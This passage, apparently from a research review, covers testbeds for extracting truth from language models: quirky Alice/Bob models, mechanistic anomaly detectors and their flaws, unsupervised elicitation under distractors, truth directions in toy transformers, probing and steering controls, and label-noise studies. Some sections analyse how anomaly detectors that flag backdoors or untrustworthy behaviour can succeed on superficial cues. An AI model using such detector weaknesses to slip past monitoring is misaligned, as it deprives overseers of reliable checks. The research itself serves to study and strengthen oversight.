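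Varying the wording of the questions also lowered recovery in one model, Mistral 7B. The average across methods fell from 63% to 41% when each question used one of at least ten templates, although the model answered about as well as before. A testbed that uses the same template for every question may make the truth look easier to extract than it is.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the difficulty split. First, difficulty is hard to measure. Mallen and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that several sensible measures of difficulty barely correlate with each other. In Mallen and colleagues' own models, most of the measures modestly predicted performance, but city population did not. Second, the split depends on the model following the truth on easy questions. A model could follow a different rule on all questions that happens to match the truth wherever people can check.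 Probes trained on the easy questions might then learn that rule, and the experiment with Alice and Bob doesn't test for this.

### When the split changes more than the difficulty

The same study tested whether detectors could identify when a quirky model was answering as Bob, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, flags activations that differ from those on trusted data, so it doesn't require examples of what might go wrong. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

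In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that a detector could succeed at this test by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing, since every trusted question contained it. They replaced the two names with 16 names for each character, using four of Alice's names in the trusted set and 12 different ones for each character in the test. Detection improved on almost none of the datasets they compared, and on many it became much worse.

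The division by difficulty caused a larger problem in SciQ, where over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy part and over 99% were "false" in the hard part. A detector trained on the easy part would have had almost no false statements to learn from, so it might flag every hard question as unusual, whether Alice or Bob was answering.

The city-population dataset had the same defect. The question is whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and the measure of difficulty is the city's population. The easiest quarter contains the largest cities, for which the answer is always yes, and the hardest quarter contains the smallest, for which it is always no. SciQ's difficulty measure may have failed less directly. If the Pythia models tended to answer "true" regardless of the question, their loss would be low on true statements and high on false ones, so sorting by loss would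 also sort by answer.

Johnston and colleagues describe the imbalance as extreme and unintended, but they kept both datasets to see how detectors would perform under such a shift. On SciQ, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.52 on Mistral 7B and 0.42 on Llama 3.1 8B. The change in answers may account for these scores, so we can't tell from them whether anomaly detection fails on science questions.

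Some models also never learned to answer differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues stopped training when validation loss rose, in some cases before the model had learned Bob's rule. They list failures on the modular addition and authors datasets for Mistral, and on the SciQ, hemispheres and authors datasets for Llama. Elsewhere the paper adds the contradiction dataset to Llama's failures. They say they excluded these combinations of model and dataset because there was no abnormal behaviour to detect, but their breakdown by dataset still includes several of them.

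Results for the remaining combinations depended heavily on the task. Average AUROCs on arithmetic were between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other datasets, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and were close to chance for Llama, even on sentiment and city populations, where Llama had learned Bob's rule.

High scores are also hard to interpret. One of the best detectors on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob gave different answers and 0.86 on questions where they gave the same one. Bob's answer is correct when the two agree, so the detector was detecting something other than false answers. It may have detected the use of a faulty rule, which would be useful, or only the group of names. Mistral's results on modular addition support the second explanation, because detectors did well there even though the model had hardly learned to behave differently for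 Bob.

### Test sets that flatter the methods

A difficulty setting can also be misleadingly easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that researchers have often tested methods for drawing true answers out of language models on unusually convenient data, where no other feature is more prominent to the model than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets that remove each of these conveniences.

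The experiments compared methods that use no labels, including CCS and PCA, with probes trained on the easy task of judging whether one number is larger than another. They also tested several prompting methods, including "bootstrapped" prompts, which show the model examples with labels from its own earlier answers. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, had no training as chat assistants and answered without writing out their reasoning.

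The researchers gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then added a distracting feature to the problem or to one randomly chosen solution. Adding a statement that a professor had given one of the two answers lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion predicted the correct answer no better than the punctuation did, so the difference probably reflects how strongly the model represents each feature.

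The same pattern appeared in real text. LIAR, the collection of fact-checked political statements on which the fake-news classifiers failed, also has labels for political leaning, which are uncorrelated with accuracy. When the prompt was about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments in a collection of online comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

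**Unbalanced data.** CCS and PCA compare the model's activations when a claim ends in "true" with those when it ends in "false". Both methods subtract the average activation for each ending to remove the effect of the words themselves. They did at least as well with only wrong solutions in the training set as with a balanced set. This surprised the researchers, because when every solution is wrong, every claim that ends in "true" is false, so the subtraction should also remove information about truth. With only correct solutions, both methods did significantly worse, so a designer who tests one kind of imbalance can't assume that the reverse will have the same effect.

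The more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model. CCS could reach 0.75 on the 8B model with balanced data.

In this dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore identify some safe sequences by detecting the weaker model's commands, in which case its score would overstate how well it recognises malicious commands.

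**Questions without answers.** The last dataset mixes mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no objectively correct label. A good method should give extreme scores to correct and incorrect solutions and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where *G* and *P* are the scores for the mathematics and the politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The result is close to 1 when the political scores cluster around the average mathematical score, and 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores still vary two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. The methods were therefore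 almost as confident about political values as about arithmetic.

The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and this affected some methods. CCS, for example, mostly separated the mathematics from the politics instead of true from false.

### What combining methods gained

Canavan and colleagues combined methods, hoping to make up for each method's weaknesses. They trained one probe on both the unlabelled hard data and the labelled easy data, so that the easy labels might rule out irrelevant features. They also combined 128 or 256 directions from PCA or from random probes, in case one of them tracked the truth. They weighted each direction either by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on the easy task.

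The combined PCA directions were the only methods that avoided following political leaning on LIAR, and combinations helped with some of the other distractions. But on the computer commands, no combination exceeded 0.75 when nearly all the training sequences were safe, so adding the hard data lost the advantage that the probe trained on easy data alone had. No combination fixed the overconfidence about political claims. Rescaling the directions to have equal influence made the results worse in a test with the professor's opinion, and another group's method for removing prominent distractions made little difference.

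These results may overstate how well the unlabelled methods work. CCS and PCA find a direction but not which end of it means "true", so the researchers used correct labels to choose the better end. They also read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Someone without correct answers couldn't do either. The study doesn't cover fine-tuning or the training methods used in weak-to-strong generalization, so it doesn't show whether those would work better.

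Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed. People use these methods when they have no correct labels for the task, so they could not directly check whether a method was tracking political leaning or a professor's opinion.

### Checks on a difficulty setting

Before training anything, the designer should count the correct answers of each kind in the easy and hard parts, separately for each source. This takes minutes and would have exposed the problems with SciQ and city populations. She should also check whether a simple classifier can predict which part a question belongs to, and which source is speaking, from length, wording and names alone. If it can, a detector may be using the same cues. If she finds an imbalance, she can rank "true" and "false" questions separately by difficulty and take the easiest and hardest quarters of each.

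She then needs a floor and a ceiling for the hard questions. If a model still fails these questions after training on correct labels, she can't learn much about trust from it, because it couldn't have answered correctly whichever source it followed. If the ceiling is high but the floor is nearly as high, there is little room to measure an improvement. She should report the AUROCs as well as the share of the gap recovered, so that readers can see when a small gap has inflated the share.

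The designer should also check the model's behaviour. Johnston and colleagues presented each question under both kinds of name and measured how much better the model's answers matched the named character's labels than the other character's. A score of zero or less meant the model had not learned the difference. The designer should calculate this score separately for easy and hard questions, since a model might learn Bob's rule only where it is easy to apply. She should also decide in advance at what scores she will exclude a model, and apply the same rule to every result she reports.

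If the main result holds, she can repeat the experiment with a second measure of difficulty and with each simplification removed. In the town, she could add a rumour that favours one occupation at random, make nearly all the training statements true, and ask about people whom neither source has described. If the model confidently names those people's occupations, it has not learned the limits of the information in its sources.

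The trusted set may contain errors too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests the effect of this with an image classifier that has a backdoor, meaning that a hidden pattern in an image changes its answer. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same pattern as the images to be caught, the AUROC of the most sensitive of three detectors fell from 0.997 to 0.878. When 5% contained a different pattern, the AUROC stayed at 0.997. The results may differ for language models, but the designer can run the same comparison in the town by replacing a few of the confirmed occupations with random wrong answers in one run and with B's mistakes in another.

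## Looking inside the model

A model's answers can show that it follows source A more than source B, but not how it does so. In a testbed, researchers can read every weight and activation, calculate gradients to see how each training example would change the weights, and save checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training). They can do much of this with any openly released model, but a testbed also has a record of which training examples were true, so they can compare what they read inside the model with the correct answer.

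A researcher who can inspect a model's internals still has to find the explanation herself. Ravfogel and colleagues could display the full grid of numbers showing how each token in their four-token world affects every other, but with 512 subjects the pattern they expected was hard to see. It appeared once they selected 28 subjects and sorted the rows and columns so that each subject lined up with its correct attribute. They could do this because they knew the correct attributes and had already found the pattern in a simpler model that they could solve on paper.

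### What a model gains by tracking truth

Capital cities can illustrate the four-token world, where "France Paris Italy Rome" would be a true string and "France Madrid Italy Oslo" a false one. The generator draws a hidden truth bit for each string. With probability ρ, the bit is 1 and the attributes are correct; otherwise, it is 0 and they are random. The bit is not part of the model's input, but the first pair, such as "France Paris" or "France Madrid", is available when the model predicts the last token.

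Suppose there are *K* attributes. A model that has memorized the capitals but doesn't use the first pair minimizes its loss by giving Rome a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K* and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/*K*. A model that also has access to the truth bit has no loss on true strings. On false ones, the best it can do is give each attribute a probability of 1/*K*, for a loss of log₂ *K*, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log₂ *K*.

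With 512 attributes and 99% of strings true, the average loss is 0.17 bits for the model without the truth bit and 0.09 bits for the model given it. The truth bit therefore reduces the loss by about 0.08 bits, which is already close to H₂(0.99), the reduction for a very long list of attributes.

The gain exists only because the two pairs in a string are either both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues' truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that ordinary text has the same property, so true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. This hypothesis is simpler than Joshi and colleagues' related persona hypothesis because it doesn't require truthful sources to share a style.

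The evidence from real text is weaker than it appears. It comes from MAVEN-FACT, where false event mentions cluster within documents. Ravfogel and colleagues used 71,274 mentions from 2,913 documents, and the variance between documents in the share of false mentions was 1.23 times what chance would produce. They call the documents newspaper articles, but *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes them as Wikipedia documents.

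A mention labelled "false" also need not be a false statement. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for *MAVEN-FACT* to judge each event from the text alone, so the label marks an event that the document presents as not having happened. The figures are good evidence that denials cluster in Wikipedia. To find out whether false statements cluster, researchers would need documents that had been fact-checked.

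### How one layer separates true pairs from false ones

The model that Ravfogel and colleagues solved on paper has one layer, and training changes only one part of it, the value matrix *W*. Each token has an input coordinate, which marks its presence, and an output coordinate, which holds its score as a prediction. At every position, the model makes the same calculation:

1. It multiplies each token so far by *W* and averages the results.
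2. It adds the current token's input coordinate and a marker for the position.
3. It divides the resulting vector by its own length, a step called normalisation.
4. It reads the output coordinates and converts them into probabilities for the next token.

When the researchers trained such a model on 20 subjects with 80% of strings true, *W* developed a clear block structure. In simplified form, it is

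*W*(subject) = β₁ × (output coordinate of its correct attribute) − α₁ × (input coordinate of the subject)

*W*(attribute) = α₂ × (input coordinate of its correct subject) − β₂ × (output coordinate of the attribute)

where all four coefficients are positive. France therefore raises the score for Paris and subtracts France's input coordinate. Paris does the reverse, adding France's input coordinate and lowering the score for Paris.

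After "France Paris", these contributions partly cancel, and they cancel completely if all four coefficients equal 1. After "France Madrid", the contributions fall on four different coordinates, so none cancel. The squared length of the combined contribution is larger for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is 4 when every coefficient is 1.

Normalisation turns this difference in length into a truth direction. Consider the vector at the first attribute, again with every coefficient equal to 1 and leaving out the terms that *W* adds for position. The token's own coordinate and the position marker each contribute 1 to the squared length. A true pair adds nothing more, so the total is 2. A false pair adds 1, because averaging over two tokens halves each of the four leftover terms, and the total is 3. Dividing by the length changes the position marker from 1 to 1/√2 = 0.71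 after a true pair and to 1/√3 = 0.58 after a false one. A probe could separate every true pair from every false one by checking whether this single number exceeds 0.64. (The formula for this gap in the paper omits the halving and so makes the gap too large, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Before that step, each pair's vector is the sum of a part that depends only on the country and a part that depends only on the city. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Any linear score has the same total over the two true pairs as over the two false ones, so it cannot put both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it.

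The same cancellation makes the next prediction sharper. With every coefficient equal to 1, Rome scores 0.27 after "France Paris Italy", and every other attribute scores zero. After "France Madrid Italy", Rome scores only 0.24, and Paris scores the same because nothing has cancelled France's contribution. The model is therefore less confident about Italy's capital right after a false claim about France.

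### Why training builds this structure

Ravfogel and colleagues also derived how training produces most of this structure in three large steps, using a version of the model without position markers.

The first step trains the model to predict Paris from France, which raises the score for Paris. False strings have little effect because they pair France with every attribute equally often, so their influence is divided among all the attributes.

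The second step repeats the same task, but normalisation now makes the score for Paris depend on how much of the vector's length Paris makes up. Training therefore also reduces France's input coordinate.

The third step trains the model to predict Rome after "France Paris Italy". France's contributions make this harder because they lengthen the vector and raise the score for Paris, which competes with Rome. In true strings, Paris always accompanies France, so training adjusts the matrix so that Paris cancels France's contributions.

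This derivation suggests that the truth direction begins as a by-product of the model learning to remove a subject it no longer needs. The removal fails when the attribute doesn't belong to the subject, so the same three steps produce a truth direction even if the model's training data contains no false strings.

### Training the whole model

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every weight, including those that control attention and the representation of each token. They trained one-layer models from five random starts on 50,000 batches of 128 strings, 99% of which were true.

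The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, they gave the correct last attribute a probability close to 1 whether the first pair was true or false. The truth direction appeared quite abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million strings. At about the same time, the models began to give the correct last attribute a lower probability after a false pair.

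This second phase made the models better at predicting their data but less truthful. After a false pair, the last attribute is random, so a model lowers its loss by giving the correct answer less probability. The model uses what it has learned about truth to predict an unreliable speaker, as any model trained only to predict text might do. The truth direction therefore does not make the model more truthful on any string that begins with a false pair.

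Much of the solved mechanism was still present. At the second subject, attention roughly averaged the first subject and its attribute. Each subject and its correct attribute had approximately opposite values along the direction in which the token representations varied most, so the average of a true pair was close to zero along that direction. Probes did no better than guessing before normalisation but succeeded after it.

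Other parts became harder to recognise. When training could change the token representations, they stored some of the facts, and the block pattern partly disappeared. The runs also varied more. With three layers, four of the five models computed at the first pair's attribute whether that pair was true, then copied the result to the second subject. Examining only the second subject would have revealed the truth direction in these models but not where it came from.

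### A prediction that failed

The solved model has a truth direction even when every training string is true, and one also appeared in experiments that used its fixed attention and token coordinates. Fully trained models, however, did not develop a truth direction when every string was true. They developed one when 99.9% of strings were true, though it took longer than at lower rates.

The likely reason is attention, which the solved model holds fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how training on true strings would first change attention, assuming that the value matrix already had the block structure and leaving out normalisation. France raises the score for Paris when the right answer is Rome, so training reduces attention to France and increases attention to Italy. Once the model attends almost entirely to Italy, it can't detect whether the first pair was true, but this does no harm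 when all strings are true.

The researchers had every weight, every training string and a solved model of the same task, but they acknowledge that the calculation doesn't explain why a truth direction still appears when a few strings are false.

The mismatch would have been easy to miss because at 80% or 99% true, a truth direction appears in both the solved and the trained model. A researcher who had tested only those settings might have concluded that the theory correctly explained why. The mismatch showed up in the test at 100%, where the two models give different results. Before relying on a solved model, a designer should list what it holds fixed, work out where each assumption would change the result, and run the trained model under those conditions. She should then stop holding the parts fixed, one at a time, as the researchers did with attention.

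### From invented strings to a real language model

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on natural language using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about relations such as where a person was born or what language they speak. They made false versions by replacing the correct answer with another answer to the same kind of question, then joined statements in pairs that were both true or both false. They trained small transformers from scratch on one relation at a time, with 99% of the pairs true. These models had components that the four-token models lacked, including feedforward layers.

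The order of events was the same, with the models memorising the facts quickly and a truth direction emerging later, along with greater uncertainty after false statements. By the end, probes on the last layer could separate true from false statements almost perfectly. In the one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, so measuring it at a single checkpoint could have been misleading. The researchers left open whether a direction learned from one relation would work for another.

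They then tested Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on statements about what language a person speaks. They put true or false statements before each one and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Two false statements reduced that probability by a factor of 4.55 compared with two true ones, as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts. This is more direct evidence than the Wikipedia figures because it measures how a model trained on ordinary text reacts to falsehood. The test covers only one relation, though, and a model could also become less confident because the false statements look like examples of a task in which the answers are meant to be wrong.

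Probes could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers used steering. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and added three times the difference to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so it partly reversed their effect. The researchers compared steering only with no steering. A random direction of the same length would have been a useful control, since any large change to the activations might weaken the influence of the earlier statements.

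The training history of a larger model gives only partial support to the two-phase account. EleutherAI has released checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, and Ravfogel and colleagues tested 15 of them on groups of four factual statements. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, and whether a probe could tell which kind had come before. A selection of the results:

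| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 130,000 | 85.8% | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Memorisation rose fastest early on, and the extra uncertainty kept growing after memorisation had levelled off. But all three measures rose together for most of training, and no truth direction appeared suddenly. The researchers suggest this is because the model kept receiving new facts, whereas a small model receives all of its facts early. The probe scores are also noisy. An untrained model has no knowledge of truth and should score about 0.5, but it scored 0.383, so differences of a tenth between checkpoints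 may mean little.

In Pythia, the truth direction emerged gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalisation creates it. The solved mechanism is therefore one way a transformer can separate true from false, and large models may do it differently.

### Probing soundly

A probe can easily score well for the wrong reason, so a designer needs several checks before concluding that a model represents truth.

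**Balance.** If there is more than one source, the designer has to balance true and false statements within each source, not just overall. In the invented town, 60% of the true statements but only 20% of the false ones come from source A, so a probe that used only the source tag would have an AUROC of 0.70. Balancing true and false statements overall would leave this score unchanged, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each class is. Balancing them within each source would lower it to 0.5.

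**Shuffled labels.** A linear probe that reads 256 activations, as in the main four-token models, can usually fit any set of true and false labels on 256 strings. Its accuracy on its training strings therefore shows almost nothing, so the designer should score it on new strings and also train probes on shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels of individual strings checks for faults in the test, since the probe should then score about 0.5 on new strings. A stricter control gives each subject-attribute pair a random label and keeps that label wherever the pair appears. If a probe can predict these labels in new strings, it can identify pairs from its training strings, and it might do the same with the real labels. Repeating the shuffle with different random labels shows how much the score varies by chance.

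The designer can rule out memorised pairs by training the probe on some subjects and testing it on others. She has to test it on another relation to find out whether it detects truth in general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to each other. But a probe for "expectation-inverted lying" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five kinds, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

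Negation is an especially useful test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to zero, meaning they scored the false statement higher in nearly every pair of a true and a false statement. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both affirmative and negated statements.

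The early probes may simply detect whether the city and the country belong together, which matches whether the statement is true unless it contains the word "not". The four-token world has the same ambiguity, because a string with no negation is true exactly when its subjects and attributes belong together. A designer could resolve the ambiguity by adding a token that means "not" and checking whether the probe still ranks true strings above false ones.

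Poulis and colleagues also found that the best layer to probe depends on the task. Probes could detect truth in early layers for simple facts and in later layers for arithmetic, so a probe at one layer can fail on a question that the model handles in another. When they put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the truth directions were almost at right angles to the directions found without it.

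Harder statements caused another failure. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the harder statements scored 0.82. So the information was available, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the difference. In a testbed, the designer can remove the difference in length by adding irrelevant tokens to the easy statements.

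### Testing whether a model uses what a probe finds

A model may represent something that has no effect on its answers. Mallen and colleagues used probes to recover the truth from models that gave false answers, but a probe alone can't show whether a model used that information to choose its answer. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the answer changes as her explanation predicts.

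The direction that works best for a probe may be a poor choice for changing the model's activations. Suppose true and false statements differ by one unit along each of two directions, but unrelated features of the text also cause large variation along one of them. A probe should give that noisy direction little weight. But to make the activations for a false statement resemble those for a true one, the researcher should shift the activations equally along both directions.

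Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these extremes:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two classes, Σ measures the variation within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ makes a large correction for unrelated variation. As λ grows, *w* approaches the simple difference of averages, which Ravfogel and colleagues used on Llama 3 8B.

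The study covered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. At the main layer, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in all six combinations of model and concept, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages. The best probing and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A designer who steers with her probe's direction and sees little effect may therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

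The size of the change matters too, because a large enough change in any direction will alter a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In a separate test, which steered models towards admitting ignorance, they also compared each direction with a random one matched in the same way. They caution that directions matched like this can still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

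In the four-token world, the designer can also predict the size of the effect. Suppose that 99% of strings are true and she removes the truth direction from the activations at the second subject. If the model depends on that direction and nothing else changes, it should now ignore the first pair. The probability it gives the correct last attribute after a false pair should therefore rise to about 0.99, and its average loss on the last token should increase by about 0.08 bits. If the loss hardly changes, the model probably has the same information in another form. If the loss increases by much more than that, she has probably damaged something else, which she can check by measuring the loss on true strings alone.

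A researcher can also make the opposite change by copying the part of the activations that lies along the truth direction from a true string into a false one. The model should then become more confident about the last attribute but still prefer the same one. In a model with several layers, changing the truth signal at the first attribute will have no effect if the model has already copied the signal to the second subject, even though the model relied on the first attribute's signal earlier.

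### Models with known circuits

All of these checks depend on the tools working. Trained models are poorly suited to testing the tools because nobody knows their circuits (the sets of components that carry out particular computations) beforehand. Some researchers therefore build models with circuits they specify in advance.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language for describing computations that transformers can perform. Because the compiler sets every weight, researchers know what each part of the model does and can check whether an interpretability method finds the same thing. Writing the programs is difficult, so *TracrBench* (2024) uses language models to write many of them and provides 121 programs with their compiled transformers.

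Compiled weights may look unlike those that training produces, and a method could succeed on them because of that difference. *InterpBench* (2024) instead provides 86 transformers trained to implement known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs and reward the model when its output changes as it would in the known circuit. The researchers found that methods for discovering circuits behaved similarly on these models and on ordinary trained ones, which is some evidence that results on the benchmark carry over.

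For work on truth, known circuits would be most useful for testing whether a method can tell if a model uses information or only represents it. A designer could build two models of the four-token world. One would check whether the first pair is true and make less confident predictions if it is false. The other would make the same check and store the result but never use it. A probe should detect the truth of the pair in both models, but removing the truth direction should change only the first model's predictions. If a method can't distinguish these two models, there is no reason to trust its results on a trained one.

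Studying either model would not show what training produces, because the designer would have decided in advance whether it uses the truth. The solved model of Ravfogel and colleagues is useful for a different reason. Its structure came from training, and they could also derive that structure.

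## Testing whether results hold for real label errors

Most of the label-error experiments described so far used errors that researchers generated. A model that ignores random wrong answers in a testbed might still learn the mistakes of real raters, because real mistakes have causes, such as blurred photographs or misleading wording. To compare the two kinds of error, researchers need real errors, the correct answers, and a way to change the error rate while everything else stays the same. Collections of web images contain many real errors, but nobody has checked most of their labels, so each collection has a fixed and unknown error rate.

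### Web images with chosen error rates

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, solved this problem by having people check labels. They started with two well-labelled datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of image) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). They gathered new images for each class from Google's image search and asked three to five people whether each image matched its label. After about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images, they had 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

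They then replaced 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 80% of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images that carried the same labels. For comparison, they added uniform artificial errors to the original labels at the same ten rates.

The researchers trained networks without any protection against errors and with several remedies. Their own remedy, MentorMix, favours training examples with low loss and blends pairs of images together with their labels. The table gives the peak accuracy on correctly labelled test images, averaged over the ten error rates, and how much MentorMix added:

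| Training | Artificial errors | Web errors | Gain from MentorMix, artificial | Gain from MentorMix, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% | 12.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% | 13.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% | 8.2 points | 4.5 points |

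Web errors did less damage than artificial ones in three of the four comparisons, and MentorMix undid less of that damage. A researcher who had tested MentorMix only on artificial errors would have expected much larger gains than it gave on the web images.

Earlier studies with artificial errors had found that networks learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, so a researcher can stop training before the network memorises the errors (early stopping). Jiang and colleagues saw the expected fall from peak to final accuracy with artificial errors, but a much smaller fall with web errors. On Stanford Cars it was close to zero at some error rates. Early stopping therefore has less to offer with web errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the patterns first when the errors are real, but a small fall could also mean that the network learned the errors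 late and that they did little harm.

The way the web errors arose may partly explain these results. An image search for a car model might return a picture of its engine, which belongs to none of the 196 classes. A random flip instead labels a picture of one model as another, which conflicts with the correctly labelled pictures of the first model. The engine picture doesn't conflict with anything the test covers, so a network could memorise it with little loss of test accuracy.

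### Errors by paid annotators

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied errors that people made while labelling. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which are tiny colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. Three workers labelled each image, and the original labels served as the ground truth. Using one worker's label per image gave an error rate of 17% to 18%, and using the majority label gave 9%. They also made a harder set, with 40% errors, by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they collected one label per image, and 40% of those labels were wrong.

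Some of these errors are debatable. Several CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

To test whether errors depended on the individual image, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to sort each class into five groups of similar images. They then calculated how often the workers gave each wrong label within each group. If errors depended only on the true class, all five groups of deer would have had the same mix of wrong labels, apart from chance. For comparison, the researchers generated artificial labels with this property, using the same overall transition matrix as the workers' labels. The workers' error patterns varied much more between groups than the artificial ones did (*p* = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). The exact *p*-value means little because the ten repeated measurements behind it reuse the same human labels, but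 the differences between groups are also visible in the researchers' plots.

This dependence made the errors more harmful. On CIFAR-10, a network with no protection against label errors was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate when trained on the workers' labels than on the matched artificial ones, and 9 points less accurate at the 40% error rate. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only about 1 point. The gap nearly vanished with DivideMix, a method that discards suspect labels and treats those images as unlabelled.

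Real label errors were usually less harmful than artificial ones in the study by Jiang and colleagues, and more harmful in the study by Wei and colleagues. The studies differed in both their real and their artificial errors. Wei and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers, who had to choose from a list of classes, so each mistake gave an image the label of another listed class. Jiang and colleagues used web images, which could belong to none of the listed classes. Their artificial errors were uniform, while those of Wei and colleagues reproduced the workers' tendency to confuse trucks with automobiles, so only the comparison by Wei and colleagues isolates the effect of the individual image.

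Some findings hold for real label errors. *LARP* (2025), which studies how to filter training data before anyone knows which model will use it, reran one of its image experiments with a set of these workers' labels in place of uniform errors and got similar results.

### Confusable errors in text

*NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of error in text. Its dataset contains 89,143 instructions from the how-to website wikiHow, and a model has to choose the purpose of each from 158 options. For example, the purpose of "Check calories on food packaging" is "Losing Weight".

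The experiment compares two kinds of label error at rates of 10, 20, 40 and 60%. One is uniformly random. The researchers call the other "real-world" noise, but a program made it by replacing instructions with the most similar ones that had a different purpose, starting with the closest matches, and leaving the labels unchanged. "Rinse off the paste using warm water", which came from advice on making skin look lighter, therefore received the label "Coloring Hair". This noise imitates one mistake people can make, confusing similar instructions, but the experiment doesn't measure how often they make it.

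Wu and colleagues conclude that models generalise better with the confusable errors than with random ones, but that many remedies stop working. They base the first claim on test accuracy, which stayed flatter over 20 passes through the data. Peak accuracy doesn't support that claim. For BART, the pretrained language model they used most, it differed by no more than half a point between the two kinds of error at the lower error rates. At the 60% rate, it was 49.8% with confusable errors and 51.5% with random ones.

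The evidence on remedies is also more specific than the conclusion. These are the average gains over plain training, calculated from the paper's results at the four error rates:

| Remedy | How it works | Gain with random errors | Gain with confusable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Two networks pick low-loss examples for each other | 1.2 points | −0.2 points |
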